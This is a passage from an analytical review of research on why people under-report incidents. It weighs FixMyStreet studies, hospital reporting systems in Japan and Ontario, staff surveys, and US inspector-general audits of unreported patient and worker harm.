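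Figueiras and colleagues' trial in northern Portugal, *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), shows that attention can greatly increase reporting. The researchers randomly assigned areas either to receive hour-long visits teaching doctors about reporting suspected side effects or to receive none. There were 1,388 doctors in the visited areas and 5,063 in the rest. The researchers did nothing to change how anyone answered the reports. Reporting rose roughly tenfold relative to the other doctors, with a margin of error from about four times to 28 times. The difference was greatest in the first four months and remained statistically significant for twelve.

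The tenfold rise looks large next to the 79% in Kampala because it started from a very low rate. Before the visits, these doctors sent in 7.6 reports per thousand doctors per year, and afterwards they sent in roughly one for every ten doctors per year.

Other programmes have also increased reporting only temporarily. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes one for doctors and nurses in which reporting rose during the programme and then returned to its old level. Reporting in a comparison group hardly changed. *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* also found temporary gains in a German programme for doctors who practise complementary medicine.

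A manager who sees reports fall after a launch can't conclude that staff think reporting is pointless, because they may just need reminding. The drug trials also don't show that forgetting was the only cause of the decline. Some doctors might have given up because they heard nothing after their first report, and comparing doctors who had a visit with those who didn't can't separate disappointment from forgetting.

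Kampala provides a better test because the researchers asked both groups the same fifteen questions. Both groups therefore had regular reminders, but a gap still opened between them. Attention can't fully explain that gap, although it may well matter more than replies do when people barely know that a reporting system exists.

### What the FixMyStreet records show

Experiments like these are rare, but reporting websites record what their users do. FixMyStreet forwards each report to the local council and lets anybody mark the problem as fixed. Sjoberg and colleagues obtained all 399,364 reports that 154,957 people sent between February 2007 and February 2013. The typical user reported once, but one sent 2,108 reports. The charity that runs the site said these were all genuine and attributed the number to the user's diligence.

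The raw rates of repeat reporting, 24.1% among people whose first problem was fixed and 13.6% among everyone else, are misleading. Four-fifths of the fixes were recorded only because the person who reported the problem came back to tick a box, and people who do that are more likely to report again whatever the council does. The second report could also have come before the fix, in which case the fix can't have prompted it.

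The researchers dealt with the first problem by excluding everyone who had marked their own report as fixed. They counted a fix only if somebody else recorded it within 35 days of the report, and a second report only if it arrived after those 35 days and within a year. They also adjusted for the date, the council, the type of problem and whether the first report included a photo, which is a rough sign of enthusiasm. With these adjustments, they estimated that 11.6% of people would report again if their problem was not fixed and 18.2% if it was, which is the 57% increase that people usually quote.

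Some accounts give 54% instead, a figure from an earlier version of the study, the World Bank working paper *The Effect of Government Responsiveness on Future Political Participation* (2015). The later manuscript has 11.6% and 18.2% in its results section but 11.3% and 17.4% in its discussion. The second pair works out at 54% and is probably left over from the earlier analysis. The discrepancy doesn't matter much, because either way the difference is six or seven percentage points and more than four in five people did not report again within the year, even when somebody had fixed their problem.

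Whether the first report was fixed also mattered less in the long run. Attaching a photo to that report predicted how many reports a person sent over the year better than getting it fixed did. Enthusiasm seems to sustain reporting more than early success does.

The remaining worry is that a confounder might cause both the fix and the second report. *Grounds for Optimism about Grounds for Optimism*, Robinson's (2017) commentary on the study, gives the example of a pothole on a busy road. Residents are likely to report it, but the council is also likely to find it on its own and may fix it for reasons unrelated to the report.

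This matters less than it might seem for explaining what keeps people reporting. As Robinson points out, somebody who believes her report got the pothole filled has a reason to send another, whether or not she is right. A more serious possibility is that people who use busy roads get quicker repairs and also come across more potholes to report, or that people who write clear reports may get better service and also enjoy writing them. The researchers adjusted for 187 detailed categories of problem and the estimate barely changed, but they had no measure of how much somebody drives or how well she writes. They say they cannot establish causation.

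*The Effect of Election Proximity on Government Responsiveness and Citizens' Participation* (Dipoppa and Grossman, 2020) partly avoids this problem. It also uses FixMyStreet, but it compares times near an election with other times, rather than people whose problems were fixed with people whose problems weren't. Districts in England vote on different schedules, which don't depend on how willing residents are to report potholes. If councillors try harder when they want votes, elections produce periods of greater responsiveness that are unrelated to the character of the people reporting.

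Councils dealt with requests faster in the months before an election, and residents sent more requests then. The increase in requests came from the districts where the council was more responsive.

Elections bring leaflets and arguments about the state of the roads as well as faster repairs, so reports may rise before polling day just because people are more interested in local affairs. But if campaigning alone had caused the increase, reports should also have risen in districts with unresponsive councils. This comparison doesn't fully rule out campaigning, because a close race could make the council work faster and the parties campaign harder in the same district. Still, this design has different weaknesses from the original study, and its results support the same conclusion.

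### Sixteen years at one Japanese hospital

Hospital records rarely give evidence as clear as an experiment does. In *Change in the Number of Patient Safety Reports*, Koike, Ito and colleagues (2022) examined 96,332 reports that staff at a large Japanese teaching hospital filed between April 2004 and March 2020. The number of reports per worker rose over the period, so reporting does not necessarily decline as a system ages.

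Reports of near misses and of incidents that did no lasting harm increased first. Reports of incidents that harmed a patient enough to require treatment increased only later, as did the total for incidents during procedures. Reports of the most serious incidents, including deaths, did not change significantly, perhaps because there were so few. Koike and colleagues interpret this as staff first getting into the habit of reporting and then overcoming their fear of blame. That fits the theory that fear mainly suppresses reports that could get somebody into trouble. But nobody counted the unreported incidents, so the figures could also have changed because procedures became safer or riskier.

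The hospital's safety department sent staff positive feedback, but it also declared a blame-free policy, trained everyone annually, published a monthly newspaper to encourage reporting and kept improving the electronic form. There was no comparison hospital, so the rise in reports could be due to any of these measures or to a wider change in Japanese medicine. The hospital also encouraged workers from different professions to report the same incident separately, so some of the increase may be duplicates.

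The statistics are also weaker than they look. Koike and colleagues divided the sixteen years into three periods at the points where reporting had increased, then tested whether reporting differed between the periods, so a difference was to be expected. Their abstract and methods section also give start dates for the last period that are a year apart. The record shows how reporting can grow in one place, but it provides almost no evidence of how much the feedback contributed.

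Feedback is hard to define in a hospital. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, a survey of Japanese hospitals, raises the possibility that analysing a report or turning it into a case study in itself encourages the person who filed it, because she can see that someone used it. If so, a hospital could be giving its staff plenty of feedback without writing to them.

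### From potholes to hospital wards

People don't risk their jobs by reporting a pothole, and in Kampala the reports reached the city anonymously. A nurse who reports a medication error may be reporting herself, a friend or the manager who writes her appraisal, and a prompt reply will not make that any safer. In the Australian trial, incidents of the kinds that often implicated line managers made up 17.9% of the anonymous reports and 11.7% of the signed ones, which is some evidence that staff hide their names when a manager might mind.

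Nurses also have a professional duty to report, so some would keep reporting even if they got no reply. A lack of replies should therefore reduce reporting less in a hospital than in a city.

Other differences suggest the opposite. A nurse depends much more on being told what happened after her report, because she can't see that the pharmacy has changed supplier in the way that anyone can see a pothole has gone. She also meets the same hazards on every shift and discusses them with the same colleagues, so she and the rest of her ward could learn within a month whether reporting achieves anything. A FixMyStreet user may not come across another broken streetlight for a year. If neighbours in Buenos Aires reacted to repairs they had not asked for, colleagues on the same ward probably react at least as much.

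The city studies are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of the effect in hospitals, but a poor guide to its size. They should apply best to hazards that are nobody's fault, such as a loose bed rail or two syringes that look alike, because reporting one of those is quite like reporting a pothole. They apply least well to a nurse's own mistakes, where she may even dread follow-up because it could begin with an investigation into what she did.

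A trial in Los Angeles may provide some of the missing evidence. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in which nurses choose one kind of medication error to focus on, learn to write more informative reports about it, and then hear what investigators found and what the hospital plans to do. Nurses on the pilot units liked the programme. The trial, which randomly assigned 20 nursing units to the programme or to usual care, was under way in June 2025.

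Like the Australian package, though, SAFE Loop combines feedback with training, reminders and better investigations, so even a clear success would not show how much the feedback contributed. To measure that, a hospital would have to give every unit the same forms, training and reminders, but reply to nurses' reports in only half the units. It could still fix the hazards in every unit, so the experiment would not have to leave anyone in danger.

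## Surveys and interviews: the reasons staff give for not reporting

A reporting log contains nothing from people who never report, so researchers have to ask them why they don't. Researchers have asked very large numbers of hospital staff and smaller numbers of cleaners, builders and power workers.

### Staff who never hear back

*Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) describes the anonymous survey that began the South Australian trial. Between November 2001 and June 2003, 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six hospitals completed it, nearly three-quarters of those invited. They rated how far they agreed with 19 possible reasons for not reporting.

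The most common complaint in both professions was "I never get any feedback on what action is taken", which 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses agreed with. Many also said the form took too long (54% of doctors and 44% of nurses), and nearly half of each group forgot to report when the ward was busy. Only 8% of doctors and 18% of nurses were worried about disciplinary action, perhaps because people who reported through this system had legal immunity.

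A nurse who agrees that she never gets feedback may carry on reporting anyway, so these answers don't show that silence from management put most of these people off reporting. Only about 30% of each profession agreed that reporting "is unlikely to lead to system changes", the statement closest to perceived futility. So at least half of the staff who said they never got feedback did not call reporting useless. Nurses also complained about feedback roughly as often as doctors did, yet 89% of them had filed a report at some time, compared with 65% of doctors.

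Staff were more dismissive of near misses. Almost half of the nurses and over a third of the doctors saw no point in reporting one. That fits the prediction that near-miss reports disappear first.

The NHS in England asks staff about feedback in its annual survey. The 2025 survey received 766,285 responses, from 49% of the people invited (NHS, 2026). Patient Safety Learning (2026), a British charity, highlighted the answers on safety. About 86% of respondents said that their organisation encourages them to report errors, near misses and incidents, but only 67% said that it acts to stop them happening again. About 39% did not agree that they get feedback on the changes made in response, including those who were undecided.

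The share of staff who think reports lead to action has stayed between 67% and 69% for four years, even though reports now reach the national database much faster than they used to.

The answers also vary by type of organisation. In community trusts, which provide care outside hospitals, 76% of staff said their employer acts on reports, compared with 55% in ambulance trusts. Ambulance crews hand patients over, so they may see less of what happens next.

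An American analysis comes closer than any of these NHS questions to showing whether people who get feedback report more. *Patient safety benefits when hospitals provide feedback to staff who report errors* (2016), from St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, describes how the hospital's researchers used surveys of 223,412 staff at 967 hospitals from 2008 to 2011. The staff estimated how likely people were to report three kinds of mistake: those caught before they reached the patient, those with no potential for harm, and those that could have caused harm. The researchers compared these estimates with ten features of the hospital's safety culture, such as support from managers and whether staff thought their mistakes counted against them. Of the ten, feedback about errors was the most strongly associated with reporting for all three kinds.

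An advantage of this design is that nobody had to explain why they had not reported. Its weakness is that the same person rated both the feedback and the reporting, so someone who likes her hospital may have scored both generously. The outcome was also an opinion about reporting rather than a count of reports, and the two can differ a lot. In *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture at King Abdulaziz Medical City*, a survey of nurses in Jeddah that used similar measures, most nurses said they report mistakes most of the time or always, yet 44% had not reported anything in the past year.

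The Jeddah nurses who said they reported more often also rated their hospital higher on most aspects of safety culture, but not on whether it avoids punishing errors. Similarly, Sherf and colleagues found that speaking up is more closely associated with believing one can have an impact than with feeling safe.

### Two divisions of one Canadian hospital

Interviews can show what reporting is like on a particular ward, which questionnaires can't. For *Incident reporting systems*, Hewitt, Chreim and Forster (2016) interviewed 85 staff in two divisions of an Ontario teaching hospital. The two divisions used the same reporting software in very different ways.

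In general internal medicine, nurses wrote most of the reports, and most reports were about falls and medication errors that had already happened. Staff rarely reported near misses. A nurse leader read each report and usually followed it up with the nurse involved. A doctor separately judged whether any harm had been avoidable, sometimes with too little information to tell. Reporters seldom learned the result. One nurse said, "We hit a send button and I never hear about it again."

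One doctor in this division had reported a very upsetting event, heard nothing back, and said this was probably why they had not used the system again. This is close to a first-hand account of the mechanism in the theory, except that the doctor stopped reporting after only one unanswered report.

In obstetrics and neonatology, staff from several professions filed reports, and obstetric staff routinely reported near misses. The obstetric form listed events that staff had to report whatever the outcome, such as a newborn's blood pH below 7. One doctor explained that this rule helped reluctant staff because it gave them an answer when a colleague asked why they were reporting. It also meant that staff did not have to decide whether to report one of these events when the baby was healthy.

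A nurse leader reviewed the cases first, and a group of doctors and nurses then met monthly to go through them. They passed wider problems to a committee that included every profession, and the committee sometimes invited the person who had filed the report. A newsletter called "Closing the Loop" came out twice a year.

Staff in this division could also name things that had changed. One nurse described how the hospital fixed a faulty call-bell system after she and others reported it. In neonatology, staff began to record every time a baby's breathing tube came out by accident. No individual saw this often enough to notice a pattern, but the reports together showed it was happening more than anyone wanted. By the time of the interviews, the unit had gone 135 days without such an accident, two days longer than its previous record.

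Even so, staff there wanted to hear more about their own reports, and some managers agreed that they should. The division seems to have kept people reporting by making visible repairs and replying personally, though inconsistently.

According to Hewitt and colleagues, feedback explains only part of the difference between the divisions. Obstetrics had built its own reporting system years earlier, and it volunteered to pilot the hospital-wide one so that it could influence the design. A nurse leader in internal medicine remembered being invited to a four-hour meeting and having "no clue what it was about". Internal medicine taught new staff which screens to click through, while obstetrics also taught them what to report and why. Obstetric doctors and nurses had taken a safety course together, which encouraged junior staff to go straight to a senior doctor if they were worried.

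The threat of lawsuits had opposite effects in the two divisions. Doctors in internal medicine worried that a report might end up in court. The threat was greater in obstetrics, where an injured baby may need a lifetime of care and the family can sue until two years after the child becomes an adult, but obstetric staff treated it as a reason to report. One doctor said that lawyers come because something bad has happened to a patient, so it is better to report and prevent the harm. In the formula, the threat of a lawsuit raised the burden of reporting (*c*) for doctors who doubted the system and the value of a correction (*B*) for those who trusted it.

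The divisions differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much the feedback contributed. The descriptions of typical reports also come from the interviews, not from a count of the reports. The comparison does show that two groups of staff with the same employer and software can have very different reporting habits.

Staff interviewed elsewhere gave similar reasons. Sujan (2015), in *An organisation without a memory*, found that even after the scandal over care at Mid Staffordshire, staff in an English hospital cited poor feedback, fear of repercussions, unfamiliarity with the system and a lack of equipment and training as reasons for not reporting. In *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting*, Indonesian nurses doubted that their managers were committed to giving feedback.

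A South African doctor interviewed for *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* said that the hospital's patient safety group discussed a few of the reported cases, but mostly senior doctors attended, so the junior doctors who filled in the forms never heard about the discussions. A hospital like this could truthfully say that it discusses incidents with its staff, even though the people who file the reports see no response.

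### Injuries that seem part of the job

Staff often don't consider reporting at all, so fear and a sense of futility don't explain every unreported incident. In *Hospital-Based Views and Practices Related to Incident Reporting and Patient Safety*, a doctoral thesis that draws on the same interviews, Hewitt (2015) found that most internal medicine staff would "fix and forget" a problem they could solve themselves. If a nurse caught a wrong dose, she corrected it and moved on, because the patient was fine. If the same problem kept coming back, staff came to see it as an inevitable part of hospital work.

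Workers often think about their own injuries in the same way. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a 2023 systematic review, covers 20 studies, 12 of which recorded why people had not reported. Their subjects included hotel cleaners with back pain, hospital staff attacked by patients, and surgeons with needlestick injuries. Fear and the time and effort of reporting each appear as reasons in 11 of the 12 studies. The view that the injury was minor or part of the job appears in ten, and lack of knowledge in nine. Distrust of reporting, the category nearest to futility, appears in only six.

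These numbers are counts of studies, not workers, so a reason that 5% of cleaners gave would count as much as one that 60% gave, and a reason that a researcher left off the questionnaire might not count at all. Still, futility could well matter less here, because an injured worker may get treatment, time off or compensation by reporting, even if her employer never fixes the hazard. In New Zealand, where a public insurer covers accidents regardless of fault, some workers told MacKenzie that they reported incidents because a report would support a claim.

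Staff may also come to see injuries as part of the job because earlier reports got no response. A hotel cleaner who reports her sore back twice and goes on pushing the same heavy trolley may well decide that sore backs come with the work. On a questionnaire she would then tick "part of the job" rather than "nothing will change", even though the lack of a response led her to believe both.

MacKenzie surveyed 689 workers in twelve New Zealand organisations, mostly in construction, power supply, heavy equipment and health care. She asked them to rank the five most important items on each of three lists: good outcomes that might encourage a report, bad outcomes that might deter one, and practical obstacles. The top good outcome was that the problem would get fixed, the top bad outcome was blame, and the top obstacle was a heavy workload.

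Written feedback came joint fifth among the eight good outcomes, and spoken feedback came joint last. These workers apparently cared more about getting the problem fixed than about getting a reply. The Australian hospital staff complained mainly about feedback, but they had no chance to say which of the two they would prefer. Building workers also have less need of a reply, because they can see whether someone has mended the scaffolding.

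She also cites work on unreported accidents by two American psychologists, Probst and Estrada, which supports both explanations. Whether employees reported accidents depended partly on whether they thought management had responded to an incident, and fear of blame and discipline also discouraged them from reporting.

### Comparing fear with futility

Fear was more common among the 211 cancer-care staff surveyed in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* than among the Australians. The two surveys used very similar lists of statements. About 61% of the cancer-care staff said they did not want to get into trouble, and 59% were worried about legal action. The table compares the closest matching questions from each survey.

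| Survey | Fear | No feedback | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, 186 doctors | Worried about disciplinary action: 8.3% | Never get feedback on action taken: 57.7% | Reporting unlikely to lead to system changes: 28.6% |
| Evans and colleagues, 587 nurses | Same statement: 18.1% | Same statement: 61.8% | Same statement: 29.9% |
| *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 211 staff | Worried about disciplinary action: 49.3% | Never get feedback after reporting: 33.6% | Reporting contributes little to quality of care: 30.3% |
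| Patient Safety Learning, over 700,000 NHS staff, on errors and incidents | Could not say their employer treats those involved fairly: 40.7% | Did not agree that they get feedback on changes: 39.0% | Did not say their employer acts to prevent a repeat: 32.7% |
| Patient Safety Learning, same staff, on unsafe clinical practice | Could not say they would feel secure raising it: 28.9% | No figure | Not confident their employer would address it: 44.5% |
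| MacKenzie, 689 workers | Importance of bad outcomes such as blame: 3.77 out of 6 | Written feedback joint fifth of eight good outcomes | Importance of good outcomes such as a repair: 4.84 out of 6 |
| *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, 12 studies | Fear: 11 studies | No separate category | Distrust of reporting: 6 studies |

In both the Australian and oncology surveys, around 30% of staff thought that reporting achieved little, but the share who feared discipline ranged from 8% to 49%. Whether a hospital's staff cite fear more often than futility may therefore depend mainly on how many of them fear discipline.

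NHS staff answered differently depending on what they would be reporting. When asked about errors they were involved in, more of them doubted that they would be treated fairly than doubted that their employer would act. The order reversed when they were asked about raising concerns over unsafe practice. This is roughly what the theory predicts for people reporting their own mistakes. But the questions also differ in other ways. It is easier to say that an employer generally acts on errors than that it would act on your own concern.

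Fear also tends to rank high where staff expect definite punishments. In *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, 65% of 158 staff at a Ugandan hospital called punishment by the administration a common barrier, and 59% said the hospital failed to keep reporters' names confidential. In *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, nurses in 15 Jordanian hospitals named worry about discipline and blame among the main barriers, along with forgetting. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of research on hospital nurses, includes a survey of 251 Iranian nurses who feared demotion and financial penalties.

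Some poorer countries and some richer ones do not fit this pattern. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, staff complained about lack of feedback (31%) and long or complicated forms (30%), and 77% had filed no report in the past year.

Some of the variation probably comes from the wording of the questions. The Ugandan staff were asked whether punishment was a common barrier at their hospital, while the Australians were asked whether they were worried themselves. People may find it easier to say that their colleagues are frightened than to admit their own fear.

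### Stated reasons and actual reporting

Surveys could exaggerate the importance of feedback and time and understate the importance of fear, because being too busy is a more respectable excuse than being scared. Similarly, a doctor who finds the form tedious can blame management for never replying. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that some staff may have given socially acceptable answers because they feared being identified, even though the questionnaire was anonymous.

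If people's stated reasons governed their behaviour, those who cared most about a given reason should report at a different rate. MacKenzie checked this for all 27 reasons on her lists. Only two were related to the share of incidents that workers said they had reported, and she did not think either relationship was meaningful. With 27 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one or two should turn up by chance. The Ugandan survey also found no significant association between the barriers staff perceived and whether they reported.

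More practical factors did correlate with higher reporting in New Zealand. Workers trained in what to report and how said they had reported an average of 88% of their incidents, compared with 55% for those without training. Workers who felt confident they understood the process reported more, as did those who found the form very easy to use. Those with paper forms reported more than those with electronic ones, some of whom described getting lost in menus or having to reset a password before they could start.

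These comparisons don't prove that training or paper forms increase reporting, since organisations that train their staff may be better run in general. The measure of reporting was also poor. Workers' ratio of reported to experienced incidents averaged 0.86, with a standard deviation of 1.71, which is possible only if some workers said they had reported more incidents than they had experienced. Errors that large could hide a real link between workers' reasons and their reporting, so the 25 reasons that showed no relationship may still matter.

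A single survey also can't show whether people have become discouraged over time. In the Australian data, 58% of doctors with more than five years' experience had ever filed an incident report, compared with 79% of newer doctors. This gap doesn't show that doctors became disillusioned, because a doctor who has filed a report can't later become someone who never has. Unless the reporters had left the hospitals, the more experienced doctors must have been less inclined to report from the start, perhaps because they trained when few doctors did it.

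Of the nurses with more than five years' experience, 53% saw no point in reporting near misses, compared with 44% of the other nurses. The difference could be due to years of unanswered reports or to a change in what nursing schools teach.

Staff who have given up on reporting entirely may be missing from the surveys. Somebody who thinks nobody reads her incident reports has little reason to fill in another form about them. About half of the NHS staff invited to the 2025 survey did not respond. If 60% of them would have said they don't get feedback, the true figure would be about 50% rather than 39%. It could also be lower than 39% if staff with a grievance were more likely to respond.

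## Comparing reports with independent records: how much goes missing in hospitals and workplaces

To measure how complete a reporting system is, researchers need to find incidents without relying on it. They can read patients' medical records, ask workers in confidence about their injuries, or go through compensation claims. They then check how many of those incidents also appear in the reporting system.

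Suppose a confidential survey finds 100 injuries, and 40 of them are in the employer's register. The register is then about 40% complete. If it also contains 10 injuries that nobody mentioned in the survey, its 50 injuries are 40% of the total, so there were 125 injuries, and 15 of them appear in neither source. This assumes that workers who told their employer about an injury were no more likely than others to tell the researcher. They probably were more likely, in which case the register is less than 40% complete.

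### Harm to hospital patients

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has run this check twice on patients with Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers people over 65. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), reviewers searched the records of 780 patients for signs of harm. Doctors then examined the 420 cases of possible harm and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, though not necessarily through anyone's mistake. HHS OIG described each event to the hospital and asked whether staff had reported it.

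HHS OIG published the successor, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, in July 2025. Fierce Healthcare gives its main figures in *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm events hospitals answered questions about | 293 | 266 |
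| Captured by the hospital | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%), with another 16% unclear |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 (70%) | 17 of 48 with enough information (35%) |
| Led to a change | 5 of 40 (13%) | 11 of 48 (23%) |

Hospitals seem to have become better at finding harm, but this doesn't show that staff became more willing to report it. The 2025 figure includes harm that hospitals found through other surveillance systems. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals most often caught events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). The 2012 figure also includes more than staff reports, since 11 of the 40 events were in specialised systems such as infection logs. Hospitals also answered the first survey about two years after the events and the second about five years after, so they may have lost track of some reports.

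The 2012 results don't fit well with the prediction that people who find reporting futile stop reporting minor events first. Staff had reported only two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood thinners. Across the whole sample, staff were about as likely to report temporary harm as more serious harm. The 2025 study also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than less severe ones.

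A likely reason is that staff often don't think of harm as an incident. Hospital administrators said that staff would not have seen 62% of all the events in the 2012 study as reportable, for example because there was no visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Staff reported every patient fall, but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews had a list of events that staff must report. The obstetric staff whom Hewitt and colleagues interviewed in Ontario had such a list and found that it made reporting easier.

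Another 25% of events were of kinds that staff usually report. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed somebody else would file the report. If staff had reported all of these events, the share of events reported would have risen from 14% to 38%. This roughly indicates how much hospitals could gain by encouraging staff to report what they already recognise as incidents. The estimate may be too low, because a nurse who expected a useful response might also report borderline cases. It also relies on the judgement of administrators, who may be more comfortable saying that staff were confused than that staff had given up on reporting.

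The 2012 study also tracked what happened to the 40 reports. Hospitals investigated 28 and skipped the other 12 because they thought the events were isolated and unlikely to recur. Five reports led to a change in policy or practice, three of them only after the hospital had reviewed several events together. Administrators said that most of the events did not reveal a wider problem, or that the hospital already had precautions in place. They may well be right, but a nurse who judged by these results would put the chance that her report changes anything at one in eight. That is well below the 30% she would need to keep reporting if she felt no duty to, as in the earlier worked example.

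### From the hospital to the regulator

Hospitals also failed to report some harm that they knew about. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that, of 94 harm events hospitals had captured, 15 had to be reported to the state or to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals reported five of the 15. They reported only one of the eight events that states required them to report, and two of the seven unreported events contributed to patients' deaths.

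Some hospitals had misread the rules. One did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' doctors found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. The inspectors also counted "don't know" answers as unreported, so hospitals may have reported a few more than five. The exact percentage means little with only 15 events, but an earlier check had found that hospitals reported a smaller share. Of the 293 events in the 2012 sample, states required hospitals to report 35, and hospitals reported three.

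Even conspicuous injuries can go unreported. According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, the inspectors found in September 2025 that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that seriously injured a resident and led to a hospital stay.

Hospitals face little scrutiny of how well their reporting systems work. The organisations that accredit American hospitals told the inspectors for the 2012 report that they look at how a hospital uses information about harm, and would examine how it collects that information only if another problem came up. An accreditor could therefore approve of a hospital's response to 14% of the harm without asking about the rest. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that CMS make sure hospital inspections prioritise the duty to track and analyse harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG lists the recommendation as closed and unimplemented since November 2025.

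### Injuries to hospital staff

Researchers can't find most staff injuries in patients' records, so they usually ask the staff. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* (Zadow et al., 2017) compared a survey of 214 Australian hospital employees in 18 teams with the hospital's injury register. It gives the "concordance" between the injury rates in the two sources as 36%, but according to a University of South Australia press release (2017), only 4% of the injuries were registered.

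The two figures probably measure different things. The researchers linked the survey to the register by team, so they could not check whether a particular nurse's injury was registered. The 4% appears to be the number of registered injuries as a share of the number in the survey. The 36% may describe how closely the two sources agree about which teams have high injury rates. If every team registered exactly one injury in 25, for example, the register would contain only 4% of injuries but would still rank the teams perfectly. Neither the paper's abstract nor the press release explains its calculation, so this is only a plausible reading, and neither figure can safely be treated as the share of injuries that staff reported.

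According to the same press release, staff reported 73% of physical injuries but only 35% of psychological ones, such as trauma after a violent encounter. Similar numbers of staff had each kind, which implies they reported roughly half of all injuries. That is hard to reconcile with the 4% on the register, unless most reports never reached it or many staff counted an informal conversation with their manager as a report.

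*Obscured by administrative data*, by Sabbath, Boden and colleagues, compared survey answers with injury records for 1,568 nurses and care assistants at two Boston hospitals, matching them person by person. In the survey, 244 workers said they had had an injury in the previous year that was serious enough to need medical advice, treatment or time off work. The hospitals' database was missing more than 60% of them. Only about 6% of all the workers were recorded as injured in both sources, while another 10% were recorded only in the survey. The database listed 126 injured workers, about half the survey's total, but some of them had not mentioned an injury in the survey, so comparing the totals alone would understate the gap.

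Yet 73% of the injured workers said they had formally reported an injury, and at least about half of those who said so were not in the database. Some may have got the date wrong, and the researchers counted only database entries that met the federal definition of a recordable injury. Still, a large part of the gap seems to arise after workers report their injuries, and that part can't be explained by workers believing that reporting is futile.

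Sabbath and colleagues suggest that the undercount may be greater for Black workers, because 16% of them had an injury that was missing from the database, compared with 9% of white workers. But Black workers were also more likely to be injured (27% against 14%), and about 60% of the injured workers in each group had an injury missing from the database. The database therefore understates the percentage-point gap in injuries between the two groups, but these numbers don't show that a larger share of Black workers' injuries goes unrecorded.

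### The undercount in American injury statistics

Most American employers with at least ten staff must keep a log of injuries that need more than first aid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its annual national injury estimates on a sample of these logs, so the estimates will be too low if employers leave injuries out.

The House Committee on Education and Labor's *Hidden Tragedy* (2008) collected evidence that workplace injuries were going unrecorded. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it as an attack on the Bush administration's record, but many of its numbers come from academic research. Researchers at Michigan State University found that employers' logs included only about a third of the injuries in other databases. A study of six states was less alarming and found that the official survey included at most 76% of lost-time injuries.

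Employers are responsible for only part of this gap. At that time the official survey left out about a fifth of the workforce, including government employees and the self-employed. Compensation claims also follow different rules from the logs. *Injured Workers' Underreporting in the Health Care Industry*, by Galizzi, Miesmaa and colleagues, cites an estimate by Leigh, Marcin and Miller that between 33% and 69% of injuries are missing from the official figures, a wide range because the result depends so much on the method.

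Galizzi and colleagues also made their own comparison of injury logs and compensation records at two hospitals and two nursing homes in Massachusetts. The logs accounted for only a third of the compensation records. In Massachusetts the employer files the compensation claim, so the worker can't have hidden an injury that led to a claim but was missing from the log. However, the facilities supplied records for different years, and some claims may have been for injuries too minor to belong in the log.

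Workers also left some injuries unreported. They reported 63% of the serious ones, and their reasons for not reporting included time pressure and worries about income and reputation. The problem could be worse, since only about a third of those invited answered the first survey. Five of the nine facilities that had agreed to take part also withdrew, some because they feared the questions would lead staff to make demands.

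The United States has largely solved the problem of missing reports for workplace deaths. Until 1992, estimates of how many people died at work each year ranged from 3,000 to 11,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then began to check employers' reports against death certificates, compensation records, police reports and news stories. Doing the same for injuries would be harder, because a sprained back appears in fewer records than a death.

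The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, relied on audits of employers' injury records. The House committee's staff called the audits ineffective and accused the agency of using them to defend the official figures. Even a careful auditor who compares the injury log with the company's medical files will find only the injuries that someone told the company about. To find the others, she has to talk to workers away from their managers or look at records the company doesn't control.

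### Do employers that act on reports get more complete ones?

These studies show that many incidents go unreported, but they provide much less evidence on whether follow-up would change that. Testing this requires comparing the share of incidents reported in places that respond well to reports with the share in places that don't.

The 2012 inspector general's report allows a rough comparison between falls and catheter infections. Hospital safety work often focuses on falls, so a nurse who reports one has good reason to expect follow-up. Catheter infections were common enough for staff to have got used to them. But falls are also sudden and obvious, and hospitals train staff to report them, so expected follow-up is only one of several explanations for the difference in reporting.

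In a survey by Boden, Petrofsky and colleagues, *Understanding the Hospital Sharps Injury Reporting Pathway*, staff at two teaching hospitals said they had reported 62 of 78 injuries from needles and other sharp objects. According to the review *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, workers who rated their unit's safety practices more highly were more likely to say they had reported. A unit with good safety practices presumably acts on more reports, but it may also have better training and an easier reporting form.

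Zadow and colleagues found that staff were more emotionally exhausted where they thought senior managers protected their psychological health poorly, and exhaustion was the strongest predictor of unreported injuries. Managers who neglect exhausted staff may well neglect injury reports too. A simpler explanation is that exhausted staff don't want to fill in a form. People could also become exhausted because nobody helped them after an injury. The study covered eighteen teams at one hospital, which is too few to separate these possibilities.

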